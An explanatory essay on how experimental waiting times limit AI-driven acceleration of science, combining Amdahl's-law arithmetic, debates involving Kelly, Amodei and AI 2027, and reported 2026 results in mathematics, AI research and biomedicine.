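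If each round takes people 10 days of thinking and 20 of waiting, and an AI thinks 100 times faster, the right-hand side is 30/20.1, or 1.49. It stays below 1.5 however fast the AI thinks, so an AI that needs 30 rounds where people need 20 can't finish sooner. With no waiting, the right-hand side is s, so an AI that thinks 100 times faster could need almost 100 times as many rounds as people and still finish sooner.

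| Waiting per round, with 10 days of thinking | Limit on r at 10 times the speed | At 100 times | At any speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 1 day | 5.5 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 days | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 20 days | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 90 days | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If an AI needs fewer rounds than people, r is below 1 and the AI finishes first even if it thinks at human speed. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline. Nobody has shown a similar ratio across real laboratory research, where results are noisy and the right hypothesis may be one that nobody has considered.

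The rule treats speed and the number of rounds as separate, but a fast AI can use its speed to reduce the number of rounds. Instead of thinking for a tenth of a day in each round, it could think for a whole day, equivalent to 100 days of human thought. Each round would then take 21 days instead of 20.1. If the extra thought saved one round in 20, the project would take 19 × 21 = 399 days, slightly less than the 402 it would otherwise take. When waiting dominates, an AI should therefore think far more about each experiment than a person could, as long as the extra thought keeps improving the choice of experiment.

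### A three-year project in biomedicine

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, made a similar calculation for a typical 36-month doctoral project. They assumed 24 months of cognitive work, such as reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months in the laboratory, three of which are fixed by how fast cells and animals grow.

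If AI does the cognitive work 100 times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes 12.2 months, about a third of the original time. If robots also speed up the other nine laboratory months by a factor of 25, it takes 3.6 months. The three months of biology then make up 83 per cent of the project, up from 8 per cent originally.

The factors of 100 and 25 come from the higher end of published results on single tasks. In one of these results, an AI wrote an encyclopaedia-style article in eight minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply the factors to projects they had led. Those projects had taken 72 months on average, with 73 per cent of that time spent outside the laboratory. All seven researchers who answered the question on experiment design thought the factor was too high. Seven of the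 eight thought the same about the factors for running experiments and for forming hypotheses.

The 24 months may include time spent waiting for other people. The researchers count ethics approval and publication as cognitive tasks, but most of that time is waiting. They cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and a finding that reviewers spend about six hours on a paper in each round. Faster thinking shortens only those six hours. If six of the 24 months were spent waiting for committees, editors and co-authors, an AI that thinks a hundred times faster would need 18.2 months for the project instead of 12.2.

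Institutions can shorten waits of this kind, so these waits should be counted separately from physical limits such as the time a cell takes to grow. The same paper describes an automated protein-engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays. The scientists who ran it thought better planning could have cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks.

### When one batch can replace many rounds

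Waiting times add up only when experiments follow one another. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, and a chemist can mix the compounds without changing their effects. She can find it by testing a mixture of 512, then repeatedly halving the group that must contain it. This takes ten tests, the minimum for 1,024 possibilities, but it also takes ten rounds, because each mixture depends on the previous result.

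She can also get the answer in one round. She numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number in binary, using ten digits. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. She puts all ten mixtures in the incubator together. If only the first, third and fourth kill the bacterium, the active compound is number 1011000000, which is 704. At 30 days a round, the batch takes 30 days instead of the 300 needed for ten rounds. One false reading would lead her to the wrong compound, but four more well-chosen mixtures would let her correct a single error.

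The batch works because the chemist can write down all ten questions before she has any answers. A biologist looking for the lowest effective dose among 96 can't batch seven tests the same way, because each test shows only whether the answer lies above or below one dose. Testing seven doses together would leave about 12 candidates.

In many projects, the next experiment can't start until the previous one ends. A chemist can't improve a compound that nobody has found yet, and a doctor shouldn't give volunteers a higher dose before seeing how they respond to a lower one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes similar problems in computing, including the simulation of some physical systems. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the steps must run in order even with extra processors.

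A well-equipped laboratory can sometimes avoid waiting for results by running every possible follow-up experiment at once. If each yes-or-no result leads to one of two next experiments, covering every branch of a ten-round project takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 experiments, of which the project needs only ten. Covering 20 rounds would take more than a million. Where experiments are cheap, this approach can save a few rounds of waiting, and a fast AI could easily do the planning, but the number of experiments soon exceeds what any laboratory could run.

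### Kevin Kelly's "thinkism"

The best-known argument that experiments will hold AI back is Kevin Kelly's *Thinkism* (2008). Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, was responding to predictions that a smarter-than-human AI would transform the world within days. In the version he quotes, the AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to online laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly sees in this "a confusion between intelligence and work". He calls the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems "thinkism".

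He argues that no intelligence could work out how cells age by reading everything published so far, because scientists haven't yet collected the data that would settle the question. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run fast, but researchers have to check them against living cells, and the speed of that check depends on the cells.

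The arithmetic supports Kelly against anyone who expects work that needs many rounds of slow experiments to produce results in days. It supports less strongly his suggestion that thinking may be only a small part of science. The eight biomedical researchers put nearly three-quarters of their project time outside the laboratory, although some of that was waiting too. Despite the title of his essay, Kelly also expects AI to accelerate science and to ask questions no person would.

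*Think Twice* (2013), a blog reply to Kelly, argues that an AI could run experiments faster, make each one more efficient, run many in parallel and choose better ones. It describes a screening machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Such machines fit more experiments into each round, so they save time only when one batch can replace several rounds.

The reply also suggests making experiments smaller, for example by dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of a weight from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. This can work very well in physics. An object takes about 3.3 seconds to fall 55 metres and 0.014 seconds to fall a millimetre, which is over 200 times faster. But using a smaller dish doesn't make a cell divide any sooner.

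The essay's most important claim is that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. Needing a hundredth as many experiments would transform any field, but the essay offers only historical cases, with no example from a laboratory. For instance, the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build hot-air balloons, yet the first recorded flight was in 1783. Such cases show that people can overlook what they already have the means to do, but not how often this happens, because nobody can list the rejected ideas that really would have failed.

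*Think Twice* calls it absurd to suppose that thinking ten million times faster would have a negligible effect on science. In the 20-round project, that speedup would save two more days than thinking 100 times faster.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei rejects both the view that AI would transform everything in days and the view that it would add little. He names five limits: slow experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. He suggests asking how much each increase in intelligence helps when something else is scarce, and gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little from more pilots.

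He estimates that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He attributes more than half of progress in biology to major discoveries made roughly once a year, usually new ways to measure or alter living things. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long searches. He also believes that many could have come years earlier, and that most don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel.

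One of his examples is CRISPR, the gene-editing method that biologists adapted from a bacterial immune system. He says biologists knew of the system from the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use. But in 1987 they had seen only odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. In 2007 they first showed by experiment that the sequences help bacteria resist viruses, and in 2012 they turned the system into a programmable tool. A better thinker could have shortened the first 20 years by guessing the function sooner, but someone would still have had to do the experiments.

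Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. A thousand years in ten is the same hundredfold acceleration as a hundred years in one, but the two views are consistent if total output can grow far more than any single project can be shortened, as with the AI that runs 201 projects at once. He expects research to need some minimum number of repeated experiments, each with a minimum delay, but allows for a great deal of parallel work.

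Clinical trials are part of that delay. Amodei thinks much of their length comes from testing drugs that barely work, because small benefits are hard to distinguish from chance. A trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. An AI that designed much better drugs would therefore also shorten their trials. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for a drug that works really well.

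*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress than he forecasts, because human failings and existing laws and institutions will hold AI back more than he thinks. Other critics find the forecast too low because it assumes that AI will stay only somewhat above the best human scientists for a decade. They argue that AI could use its own research to become far more capable, build robots and multiply the available computing power. Amodei accepts in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but he expects the other limits to reduce the effect. The expected acceleration therefore depends on how many of those limits an AI could remove.

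### Substitutes for experiments

The website of *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that even very fast minds sometimes have to wait for results. It compares them to a shopper who replaces a horse with a car but still spends an hour choosing groceries. It then lists ways to reduce the wait, several of which scientists already use.

The first is to get the answer from existing data, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit. This can remove a round if someone has already made the right measurement.

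Another is to find a quicker test. The website notes that a civilisation with space flight could have tested general relativity in under a day using clocks on satellites. This is correct, since clocks on navigation satellites run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground, a difference that atomic clocks can easily detect. But the first satellite flew 42 years after Einstein finished his theory, so developing the equipment for this test took far longer than waiting for the 1919 eclipse.

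In medicine, quick tests have both succeeded and failed. Doctors measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood to judge within months whether a drug is working, instead of waiting to see who develops AIDS. In the 1980s, they also gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. When researchers ran a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. It took this slower test, which tracked deaths, to show that counting irregular beats was misleading. Amodei sees a need for a reliable quick test in research on ageing, where an early sign of slower ageing would spare scientists decades of waiting.

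Combining many tests in one experiment can save a lot of time when the results are easy to separate. Biologists can now disable about 18,000 genes in a single population of cells, a different gene in each cell, and read the DNA a few weeks later to see which cells survived. Each gene no longer needs its own experiment. The method is harder to extend to genes that matter only in combination, because 18,000 genes form about 162 million pairs.

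The website uses space probes as an example of planning around scarce experiments. Engineers spend years getting a probe right and give it general-purpose instruments so that scientists can try new ideas from Earth. The two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, carried several experiments, but an unexpected result raised a question that scientists couldn't answer with the instruments on board. One experiment gave the result scientists had expected from living microbes, while another instrument found no convincing trace of the organic molecules that microbes are made of. In 2008, the Phoenix lander found perchlorate, a reactive salt, in Martian soil, which may explain both results.

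The website's largest example of better instruments is the Human Genome Project. According to the website, planners expected the project to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the genome mapped in the last two years using improved methods. The timing is slightly wrong, because the project had released a draft covering about 90 per cent of the genome in June 2000, nearly three years before it finished. Most of the speedup did come from faster machines. Still, finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is only 1.15 times as fast as planned, and the planners had counted on technical progress from the start. Sequencing also suits this approach unusually well, because laboratories can read millions of DNA fragments at the same time, and no read depends on the result of another.

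Some instruments shorten the wait. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a materials laboratory that cut sintering, the step in which heat fuses a powder into a solid, from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes. That changes w in the break-even rule, which faster thinking alone can't do. The website proposes similar tools for biology, such as bacteria that respond to radio signals from an AI or make a whole list of drugs from one genetic order. Nobody has built these systems, and developing them would itself take experiments.

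The last substitute for a test is to build something that works whichever theory is true. Engineers gave the navigation test satellite launched in 1977 a relativity correction that they could switch on from the ground, rather than the two clocks, one corrected and one not, that the website describes. They let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days, found that relativity was right to within about one per cent, and switched the correction on. They still ran the experiment, but they didn't have to build a second satellite afterwards. The Manhattan Project used the same idea at enormous expense when it developed several methods of making bomb fuel at once instead of waiting to learn which would succeed. Covering every possibility quickly gets expensive, since three open choices with four options each give 64 combinations.

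### Economists' weak links

Economists model the same problem by treating research as a set of tasks, where doing more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster a field advances on a fixed budget when machines take over a share γ of its tasks. Suppose the machines start out costing the same as people for the same work and then become m times more productive. If the bottlenecks are as strong as possible, his formula gives a speedup of

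1/((1 − γ) + γ/m),

which is Amdahl's law. With milder bottlenecks, which correspond to setting his parameter θ to −1, it becomes

1/((1 − γ) + γ/√m)².

| Share of tasks machines do | Strongest bottlenecks, m = 100 | Limit for any m | Milder bottlenecks, m = 100 | Limit for any m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.98 | 2 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90 per cent | 9.2 | 10 | 28 | 100 |

In both versions, progress depends heavily on how many tasks the machines can do. The strength of the bottlenecks matters almost as much, because it determines whether the limit at 90 per cent is 10 or 100. Researchers have no good measurements of it for most fields. Jones proposes measuring all three quantities field by field.

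His model measures resources in money, though, which is easier to move between tasks than time. A laboratory that saves on data analysis can spend the savings on more incubators and run more experiments, but it can't shorten the fixed time each experiment takes. The milder formula may therefore be realistic for a whole field's output, while the time to finish one project with fixed waits follows Amdahl's law.

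Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to the whole American economy. In their model, even if every task but one had unlimited output, total output could not exceed the output of the remaining task. They estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, later productivity growth would have been 87 per cent lower, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. They find that growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060.

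These dates are speculative, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge. They estimated which tasks businesses automated each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, largely because automation may come much sooner than they assume. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take weak links.

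In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives a scientific example of a weak link. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This limit is unlikely to last, since AI systems such as Robin already propose hypotheses and choose tests. The time a mouse takes to grow old is more likely to remain a limit, because automating the laboratory doesn't shorten it.

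Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, instead calculates research output by multiplying four stages: finding questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. Oettl describes any stage as a possible bottleneck, but under this formula a tenfold improvement in one stage raises output tenfold, however poor the others are. Output is still zero without any testing, but otherwise it has no ceiling like the one in Amdahl's law.

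Progress per year is roughly the number of experimental rounds per year multiplied by what researchers learn in each round. Faster thinking increases the number of rounds, but only up to the limit set by waiting for experiments. Choosing better experiments and using their results better increases what researchers learn per round, which Amdahl's law does not limit.

### AI 2027 and Amdahl's law

People on the forum LessWrong had the same disagreement over *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues. It covers research on AI itself, where most experiments are computer runs and the main wait is for computing power. The forecasters estimated how long people would take to get from an AI that can do all of a company's coding to one far better than people at every mental task, and how much each new AI would speed up the work.

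| Stage | Years for people without AI help | Speedup at the start of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 times |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 | 250 times |

Dividing each period by the speedup at its start reduces 117 years to about 1.8. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, a post on the forum, objected that such large speedups require AI to accelerate nearly every part of the work. In its hypothetical example, AI barely helps with ten of 200 kinds of activity. If those ten make up 1 per cent of the work, the total speedup can't exceed a factor of 100.

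Readers pointed out a misunderstanding. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill, so a superhuman AI researcher must by definition match or beat people at whatever would otherwise hold up the work. Another reply added that it would do those tasks 30 times faster. In the example, the remaining 1 per cent would then shrink by a factor of 30, and the limit on the speedup would rise from 100 to 3,000.

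*Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* accepts this and withdraws the objection in its original form. It also notes that a milestone may take longer to reach if it requires an AI with no weak skills. The definition also doesn't cover delays outside the AI. An AI that does every human task 30 times faster still has to wait for a training run that takes a month on the available chips.

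The forecasters answer the bottleneck argument by pointing to better experiments. In their example, running experiments takes half of researchers' time, and an AI runs them no faster than people do but chooses far better ones. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone could at most double the rate of progress, but better choices could raise it further. The post's author replied that AI research involves many other activities, such as collecting data and designing tests, and that good choices in one area can't make up for every shortage elsewhere.

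One commenter suggested that better judgement and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. The commenter extrapolated from a guess that the best employee at an AI company uses computing power about ten times as well as the median employee, and assumed that an AI could exceed the best employee by twice that gap, or another factor of 10 × 10. The commenter acknowledged that this "looks quite aggressive".

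## The record so far: fields that need no physical experiments and fields that do

If waiting for experiments limits a fast AI, AI should by now have changed mathematics much more than medicine, with research on AI itself somewhere between them. Mathematicians can check a proof with a program such as Lean, which tests every step of an argument written in its formal language and usually finishes within hours. AI researchers test an idea by training a model, which takes from minutes to months. Doctors need years to find out whether a drug works. The results up to early December 2026 roughly follow that order, though the fields also differ in ways unrelated to waiting.

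### Mathematics and theoretical physics

The LessWrong writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for one year was four, so the recent annual rate is 16 times that record and at least 70 times the average for those 34 years. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

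Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. If the AI were merely good at searching, we might expect most of its results to be counterexamples, since a single case can refute a general claim.

OpenAI's most expensive result used a very large number of copies. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up". According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had found such a breakdown. They needed 88 hours, so the total was

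10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours,

or about 100 years of work for one agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars, which means only a few dollars per agent-hour.

Copies duplicate some of each other's work, so a single agent might have needed less than a century. If output grew with the square root of the number of copies, 10,000 copies would produce 100 times as much as one, and a single agent would have needed about a year.

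The origin of the work is also disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had seen a possible way to break the equations by using an outside force, a term most experts leave out. Tristan Buckmaster took up their approach about a year before the announcement, working with Alpöge and Anthropic's models. On 15 August, he and Alpöge used it to prove blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI says it started work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of this unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

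The answer affects what we can conclude about speed from the 88 hours. Even a vague rumour that somebody has solved a famous problem helps, because it makes a long search look worthwhile. A hint about the method would help far more. Neither OpenAI's 88 hours nor Buckmaster and Alpöge's year measures how long the problem takes from scratch, and OpenAI also had a stronger model than the pair had used for most of their year. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge went further and released a computer-checked proof of blowup with no outside force.

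A month after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, or 9 per cent of the approximately 4,000 it had given a model (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

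At that rate, checking becomes the slow part even in mathematics. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 per cent of the results, so people have to check more than 200 papers themselves. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is a fairly normal repair rate for new mathematics. Understanding the results takes even longer. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but is sure that some will follow once mathematicians have absorbed the ideas.

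Theoretical physicists can also test an AI without a laboratory if the question is a calculation. *TheoPhysEval*, a test from October 2026, consists of 50 previously unpublished research calculations. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, for less than $3 each on average. A world expert would typically need up to a day per calculation. The physicists at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

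Longer physics projects show where an agent's time goes. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, Astra's runs at its highest reasoning setting lasted 1.73 hours on average and cost $26.91. Half of them finished within 1.05 hours, but one in 20 took more than 5.28. Astra wrote about 180,000 tokens per run. At the 71 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured for it, writing them would take

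180,000 / 71 ≈ 2,500 seconds,

or 42 minutes of the 104. Much of the remaining hour presumably went on running programs and reading their output. If so, even a model that wrote instantly would finish these runs only about 1.7 times sooner. The figures don't include any physical experiment, which a physicist would eventually need to find out whether a theory describes nature.

### Research on AI itself

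AI researchers wait mainly for computing power. The best outside evidence on how much AI has sped up their work comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave METR staff access to internal data from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, who held some 15 interviews and examined records of benchmarks, computing, hiring and AI use.

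They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

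METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80 per cent. On a simple reading, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 would put the pace with AI's contribution alone at about 1.7 times the old one. METR regards both figures as very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3.

Readers can't examine the main evidence for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further, but outsiders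 have to take that finding on trust. METR's staff don't seem to have set out to confirm it. Mowshowitz notes that they had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The index also covers only some of what researchers do. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. A model could improve twice as fast on such tasks while its judgement about which problem to study improved more slowly.

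### How fast researchers must work to double progress

Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, has estimated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers for progress to double. The calculation in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from two sources of progress, more computing power for training and better methods. Let c be the rate of progress from computing power and m the rate from better methods. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, the new rate from methods, m′, satisfies

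c + m′ = 2(c + m), so m′/m = 2 + c/m.

If methods and computing power used to contribute equally, methods must now improve three times as fast as before. If methods contributed twice as much as computing power, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the measured speedup is uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their methods. Cotra assumes that the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, improving methods two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much effective labour. She raises this to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easiest improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which she finds surprisingly close.

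That agreement is weaker support than it appears. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

The square-root assumption matters more. Readers of a LessWrong post by METR's Thomas Kwa considered a stricter case, in which researchers need code and everything else in fixed proportions. By Amdahl's law, if coding took half their time, even instant code could at most double their output. AI help with only half the work therefore couldn't make methods improve 2.5 times as fast. Either AI now helps with far more than half the work, or better ideas can partly make up for a shortage of experiments.

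Computer experiments are well suited to that kind of substitution. Researchers can try an idea on a small model and use a scaling law to predict how a large one would behave. They can also stop a training run that is going badly. Biologists have small-scale tests too, but a result from cells in a dish predicts a patient's response much less reliably.

### Biology and medicine

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a biological discovery that its agents had made at a similar speed to the mathematical ones. About 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial immune system. The search took roughly 20,000 agent-hours, or 2.3 years of work for one agent. It needed no new experiment, because other scientists had already collected and sequenced the DNA.

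To find out what the system does, biologists have to make the enzymes, put them into bacteria, expose them to viruses or loose DNA and see what happens. Each attempt takes days or weeks. In early October nobody yet knew the system's function. It may turn out to be trivial or important, and another 21 hours of database search probably wouldn't settle which.

Credit for this discovery is also disputed. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, calls it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying, but he thinks people probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. If people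 did steer the agents, the 21 hours do not include the thinking those people did.

Rentosertib is a drug meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its development shows how time is divided in a project that goes all the way to patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

| Stage | Date | Time since the start |
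|---|---|---|
| Search for a target begins | about August 2019 | |
| Company selects the molecule | February 2021 | 18 months |
| First dose in a healthy person | November 2021 | 2 years 3 months |
| First patients in the Phase 2a trial | 2023 | about 4 years |
| Phase 2a results published | June 2025 | nearly 6 years |
| First patient in the Phase 3 trial | September 2026 | 7 years |
| Approval, if all goes well | 2029 or 2030 | 10 to 11 years |

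The last date is based on the lead investigator's estimate of three to four more years, which the company gave when it announced the Phase 3 trial. Companies usually take two and a half to four years to get as far as Insilico did in 18 months. AI therefore saved perhaps one to two and a half years out of 11 to 13, which makes the whole project about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. Even if AI had designed the molecule in an afternoon, patients would still wait about nine years for it.

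Waiting to see the drug's effect takes up only part of those years. In the Phase 2a trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on average in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The result is promising, but each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients. About two years passed between the first patient and the published results, most of them spent on recruiting, monitoring and analysis. Trials for this disease usually follow each patient for a year, because the lungs decline slowly. A faster organisation could shorten much of the remaining three to four years, but not the year of follow-up.

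AI systems that propose hypotheses run into the same delay earlier in the research process. Google introduced Co-Scientist in February 2025. It uses several copies of the company's Gemini model to propose ideas, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria, a question his team had worked on for about ten years. Within two days it proposed the team's own unpublished answer, that the DNA uses tails from a range of viruses.

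Comparing the ten years Penadés's team took with Co-Scientist's two days does not fairly measure thinking speed, because the team spent much of the decade on experiments and the system had been given one of its earlier papers, which already contained part of the answer. If Co-Scientist had produced the idea at the start, the team might have avoided several wrong turns but would still have had to test it. Similarly, FutureHouse's Robin searched the literature quickly, but the project took about two and a half months from conception to finished paper.

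### A growing pile of untested ideas

A survey suggests that many scientists now face this imbalance. Codreanu and colleagues asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI (*AI in Science*, 2026). Nearly half used it every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. Spending those hours on similar work would let them get about a fifth more done in a 40-hour week.

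About 41 per cent of them reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, and 25 per cent reported a smaller one. A small increase in the supply of ideas can enlarge a backlog. If a laboratory's scientists think of ten experiments a month and can run eight, the backlog grows by two a month. If AI raises the number of ideas to 15 and nothing else changes, it grows by seven. The laboratory then makes no more discoveries than before, unless the extra ideas let it pick better experiments. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

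The survey relies on scientists' own reports. Google, which took part in it, sells AI to scientists, but that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate the backlog. A longer list of ideas may also be a good thing, since it gives researchers more to choose from.

### Other reasons for the contrast

Waiting for experiments does not explain the whole difference between mathematics and medicine, because some fields with no physical experiments had sped up very little by the summer of 2026. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compares public records of discovery in several areas. The number of security flaws found in software had risen steeply. The OpenSSL project, whose code encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of better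 algorithms, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time it takes to train a small language model, even though a computer can check all seven automatically.

So quick, easy checks don't guarantee rapid progress, but they may make it possible once someone applies a strong enough model to the problem. One of METR's seven measures was the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. Between 2010 and 2024, mathematicians lowered the best proven upper limit on the exponent by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster method that lowered the limit to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as the total over those 14 years. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes the company's November proof of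 a matching lower limit, which means that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

Secrecy may also explain some of the flat results in public contests. AI companies have good commercial reasons to keep better training methods to themselves, so those results could change little while Anthropic's internal progress doubled.

Spending may also explain part of the gap between these fields. METR suggests that discoveries of security flaws may have risen so fast partly because companies spent so much on looking for them, and notes that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for that purpose. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used 44 times as many agent-hours as Anthropic's search for new enzymes. But extra spending can't explain the October mathematics, where a result cost no more than a modest laboratory experiment. Companies also consider how soon they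 can show a result when they decide where to spend. A proof that Lean accepts makes a better announcement than a drug that might work in 2030, so some of the difference in effort comes from how long results take to check.

Slow experiments hold an AI back both while it is learning to do research and while it is doing it. Reinforcement learning requires scoring a vast number of attempts. Each score can take seconds in mathematics and programming, but scoring a biology experiment may take weeks and cost hundreds of dollars. Slow experiments are much less of an obstacle to training where biologists have already collected many results. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over 50 years, and by 2020 its predictions were often as accurate as a new experiment.

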